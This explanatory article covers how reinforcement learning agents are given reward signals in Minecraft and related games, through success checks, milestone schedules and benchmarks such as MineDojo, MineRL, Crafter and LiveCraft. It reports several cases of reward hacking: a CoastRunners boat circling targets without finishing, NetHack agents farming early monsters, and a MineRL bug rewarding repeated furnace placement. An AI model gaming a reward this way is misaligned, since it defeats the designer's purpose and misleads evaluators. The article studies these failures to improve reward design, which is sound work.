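# How reinforcement learning agents get a reward signal in open-ended games that have no fixed win condition

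## What a reward signal is, and why Minecraft does not supply one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to earn more reward over time. Researchers often use games as environments because they take few resources to run and most of them keep a score. Agents trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and Dota 2. The rules of both games determine who wins. Minecraft has no such rule, so anyone who wants to train an agent in it must first decide what counts as doing well.

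### The learning loop

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation (in Minecraft, usually the picture on the screen) and chooses an action, such as walking forward or striking the block ahead. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number that can be zero or negative. The agent chooses actions using its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on the observation. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending.

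Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treat the computation of the reward as outside the agent, even when it physically happens inside the same machine. They do so because the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function, which the designer chooses.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counted for less:

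G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Suppose an episode lasts three steps and γ = 0.9. One policy gets a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing, so its return is 1. Another gets nothing for two steps and then 2, so its return is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, and training favours it. With γ = 0.5, the second policy's return is only 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so training favours the first, although nothing in the game has changed.

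Discounting keeps the total reward finite in a game that never ends, where a plain sum of rewards could be infinite. A discounted reward of 1 at every step, for example, adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Discounting also gives the agent more reward for reaching a goal sooner. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that earns +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The robot shows no improvement because a slow escape earns the same reward as a fast one.

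Discounting makes an agent short-sighted. A Minecraft day lasts twenty minutes, which is 24,000 steps for an agent that acts twenty times a second. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a reward one Minecraft day away is worth less than a ten-billionth of the same reward received now.

### A game with a winner and a game without one

The reward function for chess is easy to write. Sutton and Barto give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. They advise against rewarding the agent for capturing pieces or holding the centre of the board, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. They say the designer should use the reward to communicate what they want done and let the agent work out how, which is good advice when the designer already knows what counts as winning.

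Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated and practically endless world of cubic blocks, which the player can break, carry and place elsewhere. According to Minecraft's official website, the game "has no set goal". Some players mine or farm, while others fight monsters, build cathedrals, or wire up working machines from redstone, a material that carries signals.

A designer who described Minecraft's early alpha version on Game Developer, a games industry site, found that the day-night cycle led to self-made routines of planting trees and collecting wood in daylight, then digging or working on the house after dark, when the monsters come out. In machine learning terms, as *MINEDOJO* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts it, Minecraft "defines no specific reward to maximize". Some people who work on AI alignment like the game for this reason, because an agent can play it skillfully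 without doing what people want.

### What the program records

Minecraft is not short of numbers. In Survival mode, the ordinary way of playing, the program keeps track of at least these:

- Health, which drops when the player is hit, falls, drowns, burns or starves, and recovers while the player is well fed.
- Hunger, which the player holds off by eating.
- The inventory, a limited store of items the player is carrying.
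- Experience points, which come from killing creatures, mining, smelting ore, cooking and breeding animals. The player can spend them on enchanting tools and armour.
- Running counters. Minecraft Maps' *Stat type criteria* lists distance walked, jumps, damage dealt and deaths, along with counts of each kind of block mined, item crafted and creature killed.
- Advancements, a set of over 100 optional challenges that, according to the Minecraft Wiki, guide new players but do not depend on one another, so that a player can complete them in any order.

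Minecraft also has a boss, the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate dimension called the End. Killing it opens a portal, and stepping through the portal rolls the credits. The player then returns to the ordinary world, can keep playing indefinitely, and can summon the dragon again, which earns another advancement. Markus Persson, who created the game, had no ending for it until a month before its release.

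A designer could turn any of these numbers into a reward, but the program attaches no value to them, so they are not objectives by themselves. The clearest example is death, which has no set value even though it seems like the one thing everybody could agree to count as failure. In Survival mode, a player who dies drops everything and reappears at the spawn point. Death is permanent only in Hardcore mode. One advancement goes to any player who kills a creature *or is killed by one*. Bedrock Edition, one of the game's two main versions, does not show players a count of their deaths, and one player asked for it on the official feedback site in a post titled *Death Counter Bedrock Edition on World Settings*.

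The other quantities have the same problem. A full inventory suggests that a miner is doing well, but a builder should be using the blocks up. In Creative mode, where players have an unlimited supply of nearly every item and normally take no damage, inventory and health reveal almost nothing about how well someone is playing. Counting advancements would give breeding two animals the same reward as killing the dragon. The designer could weight the advancements to fix that, but the weights would reflect the designer's opinion rather than a fact about Minecraft.

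People who want a contest in Minecraft have to make this choice too. Makers of custom maps who want to display kills or deaths as a score must first create what the game's command language calls an "objective" and tie a counter to it. Speedrunners, who compete to finish games as fast as possible, have mostly settled on a finish line of their own, which is killing the dragon and reaching the credits. It works well, and the best of them reach it in under seven minutes.

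### From wood to diamond

Minecraft does impose an order on progress, because many materials can be collected only with a tool made from an earlier material. Researchers have relied heavily on the resulting technology tree. The branch that matters most for this subject runs from wood to diamond.

| Item | What the player needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Planks and sticks | Logs, which come off a tree with bare hands | A crafting table and tool handles |
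| Crafting table | Four planks | Larger recipes, including all pickaxes |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks | Mining stone and coal |
| Stone pickaxe | Three pieces of stone and two sticks | Mining iron ore |
| Furnace | Eight pieces of stone | Smelting ore into iron ingots, with coal or wood as fuel |
| Iron pickaxe | Three iron ingots and two sticks | Mining diamond |
| Diamond | An iron pickaxe and a deposit, usually deep underground | Diamond tools and armour, and an enchanting table |

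Three logs, eleven pieces of stone, three of iron ore and a lump of coal are enough to make the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamond. The diamond is hard to get because the player has to search for the ores and do the steps in the right order. Mining iron ore with a wooden pickaxe breaks the block and yields nothing, and a player without a furnace cannot smelt the ore. An agent that starts out pressing buttons at random has almost no chance of completing the whole sequence. If only the diamond earns a reward, the reward is sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and the agent has nothing to learn from.

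Several of these stages, from the crafting table to the diamond, have their own advancements. The advancements then continue to diamond armour and enchanting, and along another branch to the Nether (an underworld full of lava) and finally the End, so the game does not mark the diamond as a finish either. The diamond is a convenient stopping point because it is far enough along to be difficult and a program can check for it in the inventory.

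### Reward, score and intention

"The agent did well" can mean three things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from mixing them up. The training reward is the number the agent learns to raise. The evaluation score is the number researchers use afterwards to compare agents. The intention is what the designer hoped to get, and usually nobody computes it.

Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, makes the gap between reward and score easy to see. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced it partly because it was unclear by what measure anyone should judge an agent in Minecraft. Crafter has 22 achievements, among them drinking water, placing a table and collecting a diamond. The agent earns +1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode, plus 0.1 for every health point regained and minus 0.1 for every point lost. The evaluation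 score is something else, a geometric mean of how often the agent unlocks each achievement:

S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

where sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i, in per cent. Suppose an agent could either raise its rate of collecting wood from 90% to 95%, or its rate of finding a diamond from 0% to 1%. In expected reward, the wood is worth five times as much (0.05 against 0.01). In the sum inside the score, the diamond is worth about thirteen times as much (0.69 against 0.05). Hafner chose the geometric mean for this effect, since the intention was to find agents with a broad range of abilities, and acknowledged the catch: agents trained on the reward "only indirectly optimize for" the score.

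The two measures can rank agents differently. In the original tests, an algorithm called Rainbow earned a higher return than PPO (5.0 against 4.2) but a lower score (4.3% against 4.6%), though the difference in return is small compared with the variation between runs.

Using one number for both purposes removes that disagreement but leaves a larger one, between the number and the goal it is meant to represent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, describes an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's points as the reward in a benchmark meant to measure racing performance, assuming that points would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without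 finishing the course.

### Crafter, NetHack and Factorio

Crafter keeps Minecraft's survival rules and a shortened version of its technology tree. Unlike Minecraft, it has a built-in reward, and each episode ends when the player dies or after 10,000 steps. These differences make it quick to work with. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools built on it, compares Crafter's role to that of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits on which people test image classifiers before moving to harder problems.

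NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters, does have a way to win. The player must descend through more than 50 levels, fetch the Amulet of Yendor, escape, and offer the amulet to a god, which players call ascending. A program can easily detect this, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens so rarely that a reward for ascending alone would teach an agent nothing.

Researchers therefore commonly train on the in-game score, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and depth reached. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) called the score a sensible proxy but noted that expert players can win while keeping it low. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains agents on changes in score, but its main measure of progress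 is an estimate, based on human games, of how likely a player who has got that far is to win. Designers therefore still have to choose a reward when a game has a win condition, but they can check their choice against that condition, which they can't do in Minecraft.

Factorio is more like Minecraft. Players mine ore and build automated factories, working towards a rocket launch, but they can keep expanding the factory without limit. Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, count this as an advantage, because a test with no completion state has no maximum score for strong agents to reach. They told language models to build the largest factory possible and used the total value of everything produced as the reward. They also counted how many new kinds of item each model made, because they found that the production figure could be exploited.

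*Factoriax* (Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão, 2026) presents a fast simulator in the style of Factorio, in which whoever sets up the scenario chooses the win condition. In the paper's scenario, the agent must build and place a rocket within 2,000 steps, and it earns reward from a hand-written list of 25 achievements. It is rewarded for making and placing machines and for the parts they produce, but it must work out how to connect all the machines into a factory. A scripted player completed all 25 achievements on every map tested. The trained agents averaged 17.7 and never launched a rocket. They learned to gather resources, make machines and place them, but not to arrange them so that they worked.

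## Goal states written by hand as code

The most direct way to give Minecraft a win condition is to write a test in code, such as whether the agent is carrying a diamond, and reward the agent when it passes. This test, called a success check, gives a small part of the game a definite result, like that of a chess game, so nobody needs to judge whether the agent succeeded.

### The parts of a check

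A designer who wants an agent to fetch wool must define a success condition, such as having more wool in the inventory than at the start. The designer also sets the starting state, which includes the terrain, the agent's items and the nearby animals. A time limit is needed because the game would otherwise let hopeless attempts run forever. The agent usually receives a reward of 1 when the condition first holds, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step.

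If the episode didn't end once the agent had the wool, the agent would meet the condition at every later step and could collect a reward of 1 per step for standing still. Rewarding only increases in the amount of wool doesn't fix this, because the agent could drop the wool and pick it up again. With a single reward and an immediate end, the return at the start is γᵀ, where T is the number of steps until the reward, or 0 if time runs out. The agent can then raise its expected return only by succeeding more often or sooner.

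The code rewards the agent for meeting the goal condition, regardless of how the agent does so. In Minecraft, a player can get wool by shearing a sheep or by killing it, so a check for wool passes either way. A designer who wants only one of these methods to count has to write that into the condition.

### MineDojo's programmatic tasks

The MineDojo framework contains 1,581 tasks with success checks, which Fan and colleagues call programmatic tasks. Each has a description in English, a starting state, and a function that maps the current state of the game to 0 or 1. There are four kinds:

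- Survival tasks, in which the agent must stay alive for a set number of days. There are only two of these, one starting with nothing and one with weapons and food.
- Harvest tasks, in which it must obtain one of hundreds of materials and objects, such as milk, pumpkins or obsidian.
- Tech-tree tasks, in which it must craft and use tools or armour of a given level, for example a wooden sword starting from bare hands.
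- Combat tasks, in which it must fight a particular creature with particular equipment, for example a zombie pigman in the Nether with a diamond sword, a shield and full diamond armour.

The number is large because templates generate the tasks. For harvesting, Fan and colleagues combined every target item with different starting inventories, terrains, weather and lighting, then removed impossible combinations such as growing certain plants in a desert. One short function, "the inventory holds at least n of item X", can therefore be used for many tasks. The tasks differ mostly in their starting states, which can change the difficulty enormously. Getting wool is fairly easy for an agent that starts with shears and a sheep next to it, but much harder for one that must find iron, make the shears and then find a sheep.

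How hard a goal is to check has little to do with how hard it is to reach. In MineDojo's Playthrough task, the agent starts empty-handed and must kill the Ender Dragon. Fan and colleagues expect this to take hundreds of thousands of steps, but the code only has to check whether the dragon is dead. They gave up on writing a check for finding an ocean, even though any player can recognize one on sight. The simulator does not store the exact location of oceans in a randomly generated world, and searching the world block by block to identify the terrain would take far too much computing.

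MineDojo includes "find an ocean" among its 1,560 creative tasks, which have no success check. Most of the others are harder to define, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside. A program can easily detect the zombie, but recognizing a haunted house is harder to code.

### A check for "build a shelter"

A plain shelter should be easier to define than a haunted house, because players build shelters for a practical reason, to keep monsters out at night. In an invented example, not a MineDojo task, the agent starts on open grassland with plenty of planks, and the code checks for a roof overhead and something solid on all four sides.

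```
start:  grassland, noon, 64 planks in the inventory
limit:  6,000 steps   (five minutes)

sheltered(state):
    head  = position of the player's head
    roof  = a solid block 1 to 4 blocks above head
    walls = a solid block 1 to 5 blocks from head,
            to the north, south, east AND west
    return roof AND walls

at each step:
    if sheltered(state):  reward = 1, end the episode
    otherwise:            reward = 0
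```

The code checks at most 24 blocks, so it is fast enough to run at every step. However, an agent can easily satisfy it without building a shelter. The agent passes if it wanders into a cave or stands under a tree with other trunks in the right places. It would also pass with a plank overhead and four posts, each five blocks away, though a zombie could walk between the posts. The easiest solution that involves any building is to dig three blocks straight down and put one plank over the hole. This works as a shelter, and real players do it on their first night, but it is probably not what the designer intended.

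Some good shelters fail the check. A hall fourteen blocks wide fails when the agent stands in the middle, because the walls are too far away. Whether a house passes may depend on whether the designer's list of solid blocks includes glass and doors. Even a well-built house fails if the agent is outside when the code runs.

Each of these mistakes has an obvious repair, and each repair has a price.

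| Added condition | Bad shelters it removes | Good shelters it also removes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent placed at least 20 of the blocks | Caves, trees, the covered hole | A cave with its mouth walled up | A log of every block placed, since the game does not record who placed what |
| No open path leads outside, counting doors as closed | The four posts | A house with a small unglazed window | A search through hundreds of cells instead of 24 look-ups |
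| The floor covers at least nine cells | Boxes that barely fit the player | A small hut | More correct placements before the first reward |
| There is a door and a torch | Sealed, dark boxes | A room lit by some other means | Coal to find and two more items to craft |

The last column understates the drawback of adding conditions, because each one also makes the reward rarer. Suppose an untrained agent passes the original check by accident once in 50 episodes, and each of the four new conditions holds in one in ten of the remaining cases. The stricter check then gives a reward once in 500,000 episodes. It defines a shelter better, but the agent will probably never receive the reward.

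Code can avoid geometric checks by testing whether a shelter protects the agent instead of what shape it has. It could put the agent in its shelter at dusk and reward it if it is unhurt at dawn. But a night lasts about 10,000 steps, and an agent might also get through it unhurt on top of a tall pillar, or by luck.

The stricter check would be enough for a researcher who wants any enclosed, lit room, even a cube of dirt. But adding conditions to make it recognize a nice house would mostly create more ways for it to be wrong.

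### What one distant payment teaches

A diamond has none of these problems of definition, since the agent either has one or does not. The trouble is its distance. A skilled player needs something like twenty minutes to get one, or about 24,000 actions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997, the value at the start of a reward of 1 at that distance is

0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻³²

The error in a network's estimate of future reward is far larger than the diamond's discounted value, so the diamond has effectively no influence on training. If the same reward were only 1,000 steps (fifty seconds) away, it would be worth about 0.05, which is small but usable.

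Raising γ helps with this part. At γ = 0.999875, a reward 24,000 steps away is again worth about 0.05. But any of the 24,000 actions could have contributed to the reward, and one success gives no way to tell which ones did.

The agent also has to succeed at least once before it has any reward to discount. If a task has n necessary stages, and an untrained agent gets through each with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing them all is pⁿ. The route from wood to diamond has about seven stages, so with p = 1/10 the chance is one in ten million. At twenty minutes an episode, the agent would need about 380 years of play to expect one success.

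The estimate of one in ten is also too high, because breaking a log by hand takes about three seconds of uninterrupted striking, or 60 steps. An agent that strikes on a random half of its steps has a chance of about one in 10¹⁸ of striking on 60 particular steps in a row. Fan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their agents changed actions so erratically that they struggled to discover anything requiring several consecutive strikes, so the researchers added a penalty for abrupt changes.

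Their experiments also show that an agent learns little from a reward for success alone, even when the goal is close. In one task, the agent was given an empty bucket, placed near a cow and rewarded only for getting milk. After training, it succeeded in 0% of test episodes. The success rate was also 0% for shearing a sheep with shears in hand, and 0.3% for hunting a cow or a sheep with a diamond sword.

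In combat, agents with a diamond sword, a shield and full armour beat a spider 47.8% of the time and a zombie 8.8%, but never a zombie pigman or an Enderman. The spider result varied greatly between training runs. Fighting may be easier to discover because some monsters come to the player, while a cow has to be found.

When Fan and colleagues added small hand-written rewards for approaching the right animal, and for hitting it in the hunting tasks, success rates on the four animal tasks rose to between 42% and 63%. The policy network and training algorithm were unchanged, so what the agent had lacked was feedback on intermediate steps. In longer tasks, this feedback usually comes from milestone rewards, which are given for each stage of progress. Another source is MineCLIP, a reward that Fan and colleagues' system learned from videos.

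### Starting from an agent that already succeeds sometimes

A bare success check can still work if the agent has already had some training. In 2025 and 2026, two groups showed this in Minecraft with vision-language models, which are networks trained on both text and images. Such a model receives an instruction and the screen image, and produces commands. Both groups first trained the model to imitate recorded human play, then rewarded it for success.

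*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CrossHA, an agent that can choose the level at which it acts. It can press individual keys, give a broader movement command such as walking forward, or point to an object on the screen. After the imitation stage, it practised single decisions, earning a reward of 1 whenever its command, at any level, amounted to the same key presses as the recorded human's. In the final stage it played whole episodes of 30 tasks, ten each of mining, crafting and killing. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for every token (roughly, a word fragment) the model produced. The penalty encourages the agent to use short, high-level commands where those are good enough.

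*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used only eight tasks and no penalty. The tasks were to mine diorite and birch logs, craft furnaces and iron pickaxes, smelt gold, cook pork, and kill skeletons and blazes. The program detected success from changes in the inventory or a creature's defeat, and gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else.

Both methods assign credit by comparing several attempts at the same task, four in CrossHA and eight in GROW. Training makes actions that did better than the group's average more likely and those that did worse less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are 0 and there is nothing to compare. This is why the imitation stage matters so much. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while an agent that succeeds one time in ten million would almost always fail all eight.

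CrossHA's training gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit. GROW's gives earlier actions less, multiplying the reward by γ for each step between the action and the success, and compares individual actions across the group instead of whole attempts. If γ is too low, training can therefore discourage early actions that success depended on. Suppose all eight attempts in a group last 100 actions and one succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the average credit over all 800 actions is 0.0125. Only the last 42 actions of the successful attempt get more than that, so training discourages the first 58. With γ = 0.995, the first action gets 0.61 against an average of 0.10, so training encourages every action in the successful attempt.

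The results fit this. When Wu and colleagues raised γ from 0.9 to 0.995, success rose from 34.9% to 68.4% on crafting and smelting tasks, and from 42.0% to 59.6% on mining tasks. Success on combat tasks hardly changed, going from 45.1% to 49.0%.

Both groups tested their agents on more than 800 tasks, and the agents had practised almost none of them with the success reward. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

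| Agent and tasks | Mining | Crafting and smelting | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossHA, practised tasks | 70.7 | 83.7 | 52.1 |
| CrossHA, other tasks | 40.0 | 78.8 | 28.4 |
| GROW, practised tasks, before the success reward | 35.0 | 10.0 | 45.0 |
| GROW, practised tasks, after | 90.0 | 92.5 | 85.0 |
| GROW, other tasks, before the success reward | 41.9 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
| GROW, other tasks, after | 59.2 | 68.2 | 47.5 |

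GROW's most impressive improvement was on crafting tasks it had not practised, from 21.3% to 68.2% after practice on four crafting and smelting tasks. The agent follows much the same on-screen steps for every recipe, so learning to make a furnace also helps it make a shovel. Mining improved less, perhaps because finding and reaching a block depends more on the surroundings.

CrossHA's ability to change levels seems to help more with unfamiliar tasks than with practised ones. A version restricted to key presses did slightly better on the 30 practised tasks (70.1% against 68.8% overall) but worse on the others (42.4% against 49.1%). He and colleagues report 45.1% for CrossHA on combat across the whole benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with 52.1% on ten tasks and 28.4% on the rest.

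Wu and colleagues report that GROW has a higher success rate in all three categories than any agent they compare it with. CrossHA was not among those agents, and its success rate in crafting is higher than GROW's. Comparing the two is probably fair, because both groups drew their tasks from closely related collections and quote many of the same figures for older agents, but neither group ran the other's agent.

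These tasks are short: GROW's agent took an average of 128 steps for mining, 172 for combat, and 248 for crafting and smelting, and even the longest of these is only about a hundredth of the steps needed to get a diamond. Each task also starts from a prepared scenario with its own supplies, so "craft an iron pickaxe" tests whether the agent can make the pickaxe from what it has, not whether it can find iron. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their agent mainly performs single-step jobs and has no memory for longer ones. Success checks now work well for training individual skills, but only in agents that can already perform them some of the time, and they have not yet been extended to the long chain of tasks that leads to a diamond.

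One of GROW's tests also shows how much the exact success condition matters. The agent had to mine obsidian with an iron pickaxe, which requires aiming at the same block for a long time. It succeeded in 63.3% of attempts, while the two comparison agents never did. In Minecraft, an iron pickaxe destroys obsidian without yielding any, so the test must have counted broken blocks. A check for obsidian in the inventory would have scored the same behaviour at zero.

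### Scoring ten hours of play

A single check also measures long play poorly, because an agent that dies within sight of the dragon scores the same as one that never moved. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses many checks to address this. It is a benchmark, so its checks produce an evaluation score, not a training reward.

The agent sees only screenshots and acts through the keyboard and mouse. A separate program, the verifier, reads the inventory, position, advancements and other game data that the agent cannot see directly, and records the first time each condition holds. The benchmark has three parts:

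- Eight survival stages, from "Wood and shelter" to the dragon fight, each with its own prepared starting state and a two-hour limit. They have 89 checks between them.
- One continuous run, in which the agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to kill the dragon. It has 76 checkpoints, nearly all taken unchanged from the stages.
- Seventy maps made by players, including mazes, obstacle courses and puzzles, with 100 points available on each. One combat map, for instance, awards five points for every wave of enemies reached before the first death.

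In the survival parts, the score is the percentage of checks passed. An agent that dies loses time and equipment but keeps the points it has earned. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes every check.

Xie and colleagues tested four current agent systems on the stages, the continuous run and 20 of the maps. The agents worked from screenshots, used a keyboard and mouse, and had to act in a world that kept moving while they were thinking. None of them solved any task under these conditions. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 30.3 on the stages and 10.8 on the maps, and scored 32.9 on the continuous run. Its stage average rose to 98.9 when it had tools that automated route-finding, mining, crafting and parts of the dragon fight, so most of the difficulty was in seeing and acting, not in knowing what to do. Each figure comes from one run per task, so small differences between systems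 are unreliable.

Counting checks gives credit for partial progress, but how the designer divides the task determines how much. In the sixth stage, the agent has to find a stronghold, an underground structure that contains the way to the End. Three of the four systems scored 50 out of 100 on this stage, and none of them reached the stronghold. Half of the ten checks cover crafting and throwing Eyes of Ender, the items that show which way to go, which the agents could do close to where they started.

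On the continuous run, only one attempt in any setting killed the dragon. Claude Opus 5.5 made it with the automated tools and a world that paused while the model was thinking. A speedrunner would have counted the attempt as a win, but it scored 96.1 and does not count as solved because it missed three other checkpoints.

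## Rewards for progress along the technology tree

In Minecraft, an agent rewarded only for obtaining a diamond has no reward to learn from until it finds one, so designers usually reward the stages along the way. The technology tree provides these stages, and a program can detect each one by checking the agent's inventory.

In the earlier example of seven stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of success, an untrained agent needs about ten million episodes to earn a reward given only at the end. If every stage gives a reward, the agent earns the first after about ten episodes. Once it has learned to reach that stage every time, it needs about ten more episodes to earn the next. It therefore earns all seven rewards within about 70 episodes, plus the practice it needs to master each stage. Discounting also weakens the learning signal less, because the relevant delay is now the time between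 one reward and the next.

### The ObtainDiamond schedule

The best-known list of milestone rewards comes from MineRL, a software package for training agents in Minecraft. Competitions built on it ran yearly from 2019 to 2021, with a task called ObtainDiamond. The agent started with nothing at a random place in a new world. It saw a small picture of the game and a summary of its inventory, and it could craft an item with a single command instead of clicking through menus. In 2021 an episode ended when the agent got a diamond or died, or after 18,000 steps (fifteen minutes). MineRL's *General Information* gives the reward for the first of each item:

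| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule as doubling the reward at each stage and quadrupling it for the diamond. The list follows that rule except in two places, where neighbouring items have the same reward.

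The organisers also used these rewards as the evaluation score, averaged over many episodes, which is why later items are worth so much more. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) say in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the steep rise ranks agents that get close to a diamond above agents that reliably collect the early items. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Suppose one agent makes a stone pickaxe in every episode and never gets further, while another finds a diamond in one episode out of ten and gets nothing in the other nine. Under the MineRL schedule, their average scores are 99 and 157. If every item were worth 1, they would be 8 and 1.2.

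According to Ecosyste.ms' *Diamond Env* (2023), the environment used for the DreamerV3 agent gives an equal reward of 1 for each of the same twelve items, with small adjustments for health. The choice between this schedule and MineRL's matters less for training than for ranking. An agent normally can't reach the diamond without most of the earlier items, so both schedules encourage the same progress. Their effects differ when further progress is risky. The diamond accounts for 65% of the total reward in MineRL's list and 8% with equal rewards, so an agent trained on equal rewards has less to gain from a dangerous search.

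The steep schedule also offsets some of the discounting. If finding a diamond takes 2,000 steps after the agent gets the iron pickaxe, then at γ = 0.997 a reward of 1 is worth 0.0025 at the start of the search, while a reward of 1,024 is worth 2.5. But the agent's network must then estimate returns that range from 1 to more than a thousand. One 2021 team trained its network to predict the logarithm of the return divided by eight, which brings even a return in the hundreds below 1.

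Both schedules space rewards unevenly in time. An agent with a few logs can earn three rewards within seconds by making planks, sticks and a crafting table. Between the iron pickaxe and the diamond, it may have to tunnel for many minutes, with no reward for searching well.

### How far the entrants got

The organisers wanted methods that would also work outside Minecraft, so they added restrictions that made the contest much harder than the task alone. Agents could take only 8 million steps in the game during training, about 110 hours of play or 450 full-length episodes. Entrants could train them on a large set of recorded human games, but could not add rewards for particular items or script the agents' behaviour. From 2020 the organisers also encoded the inventory and actions as lists of numbers with no readable meaning. They retrained the finalists' agents from scratch. In 2021 they added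 an introductory track without most of these restrictions.

| Competition | Best score (out of 1,571) | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory track | 645.55 | 21 in 100 episodes |

*Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) lists a 2020 winner with a score of 72.51, but the organisers later disqualified that team for breaking the rules. An agent that made a stone pickaxe every time and then stopped would have scored 99, more than any winner under the strict rules. A few agents got further in single episodes, and the best of 2019 reached the penultimate item. According to MineRL's *useful links* page, the 2019 winners obtained a diamond in a follow-up paper, outside the competition.

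The winner of the introductory track, a team called WinOrGoHome, designed 20 useful actions by hand, wrote its own, more elaborate reward, and trained for 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the strict limit. Its agent still had trouble finding diamonds after making an iron pickaxe. The 21 diamonds it found contribute 215 points to its average score, which leaves about 430 for the other items. Since everything up to the iron ingot is worth only 291, the agent must have made an iron pickaxe in at least 55 of the 100 episodes. At most 38% of those episodes ended with a diamond. The runner-up, which scripted almost everything except chopping trees, also had trouble with this last step. It made the iron pickaxe in 70% of runs but found a diamond in only 10%.

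Agents on the research track had trouble much earlier, at the wooden pickaxe. To make one, the agent has to craft a table, put it down, face it and give the crafting command. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how rarely this happens. The agent needs to do it only once per episode, so even a perfect training run would contain only about 450 examples. Delay is not the cause, because the reward arrives immediately. A programmer can write the same behaviour as one if-then rule. Milestone rewards can reinforce a rare action only after the agent has taken it.

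The introductory track of a 2022 competition reused the diamond contest's reward schedule and added 2,048 points for a diamond shovel. According to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), one of the models from OpenAI's VPT project, which entrants could use in that track, obtains diamonds in 20% of runs.

### Why each item pays only once

Suppose the designer pays 1 for every log the agent picks up, hoping that it will gather plenty of wood. The agent can put a log on the ground, break it and pick it up again. If it does this every 100 steps, then at γ = 0.997 its return is

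γ¹⁰⁰ + γ²⁰⁰ + γ³⁰⁰ + … = 0.74 / (1 − 0.74) ≈ 2.9

A reward of 1 for the agent's first pickaxe, 1,000 steps away, is worth about 0.05 after discounting, so training favours an agent that stays with its log. To make the trip worthwhile, the designer would have to raise the pickaxe reward from 1 to about 55, even if the agent could return to its log afterwards.

In a forum post titled *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*, a participant reported that MineRL version 0.2.4 gave a reward every time the number of logs or furnaces in the inventory went from 0 to 1. Placing a furnace and breaking it again earned 32 points each time, so doing this 32 times earned as much as a diamond. One of the developers confirmed the mistake, and the team fixed it in the next version.

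The intended rule rewards each item only the first time the agent obtains it in an episode. MineRL also has a "dense" version of the task that deliberately gives the reward every time, but the 2021 organisers did not use it to evaluate entries. Repeated rewards are safe if the agent can't undo its progress. In MineRL's tree-chopping task, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each log, up to 64 logs, and it can't put a log back and chop it again because it has no command for placing blocks.

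The once-only rule stops the loop, but the designer's list still influences what the agent does. An agent that finds an iron pickaxe in a village chest doesn't need a furnace, yet it would still earn 32 points for building one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which course of action earns the most reward.

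### What the agent has to remember

A once-only reward depends on what the agent has already done. Two agents might be in the same spot with the same items and no crafting table. If one of them made a table earlier and left it behind, it will earn nothing for a new one, while the other, which has never made one, will earn 4. MineRL's observation lists only what the agent is carrying now, so the two situations can look identical. A network that can't tell them apart will incorrectly predict a reward between 0 and 4 for both.

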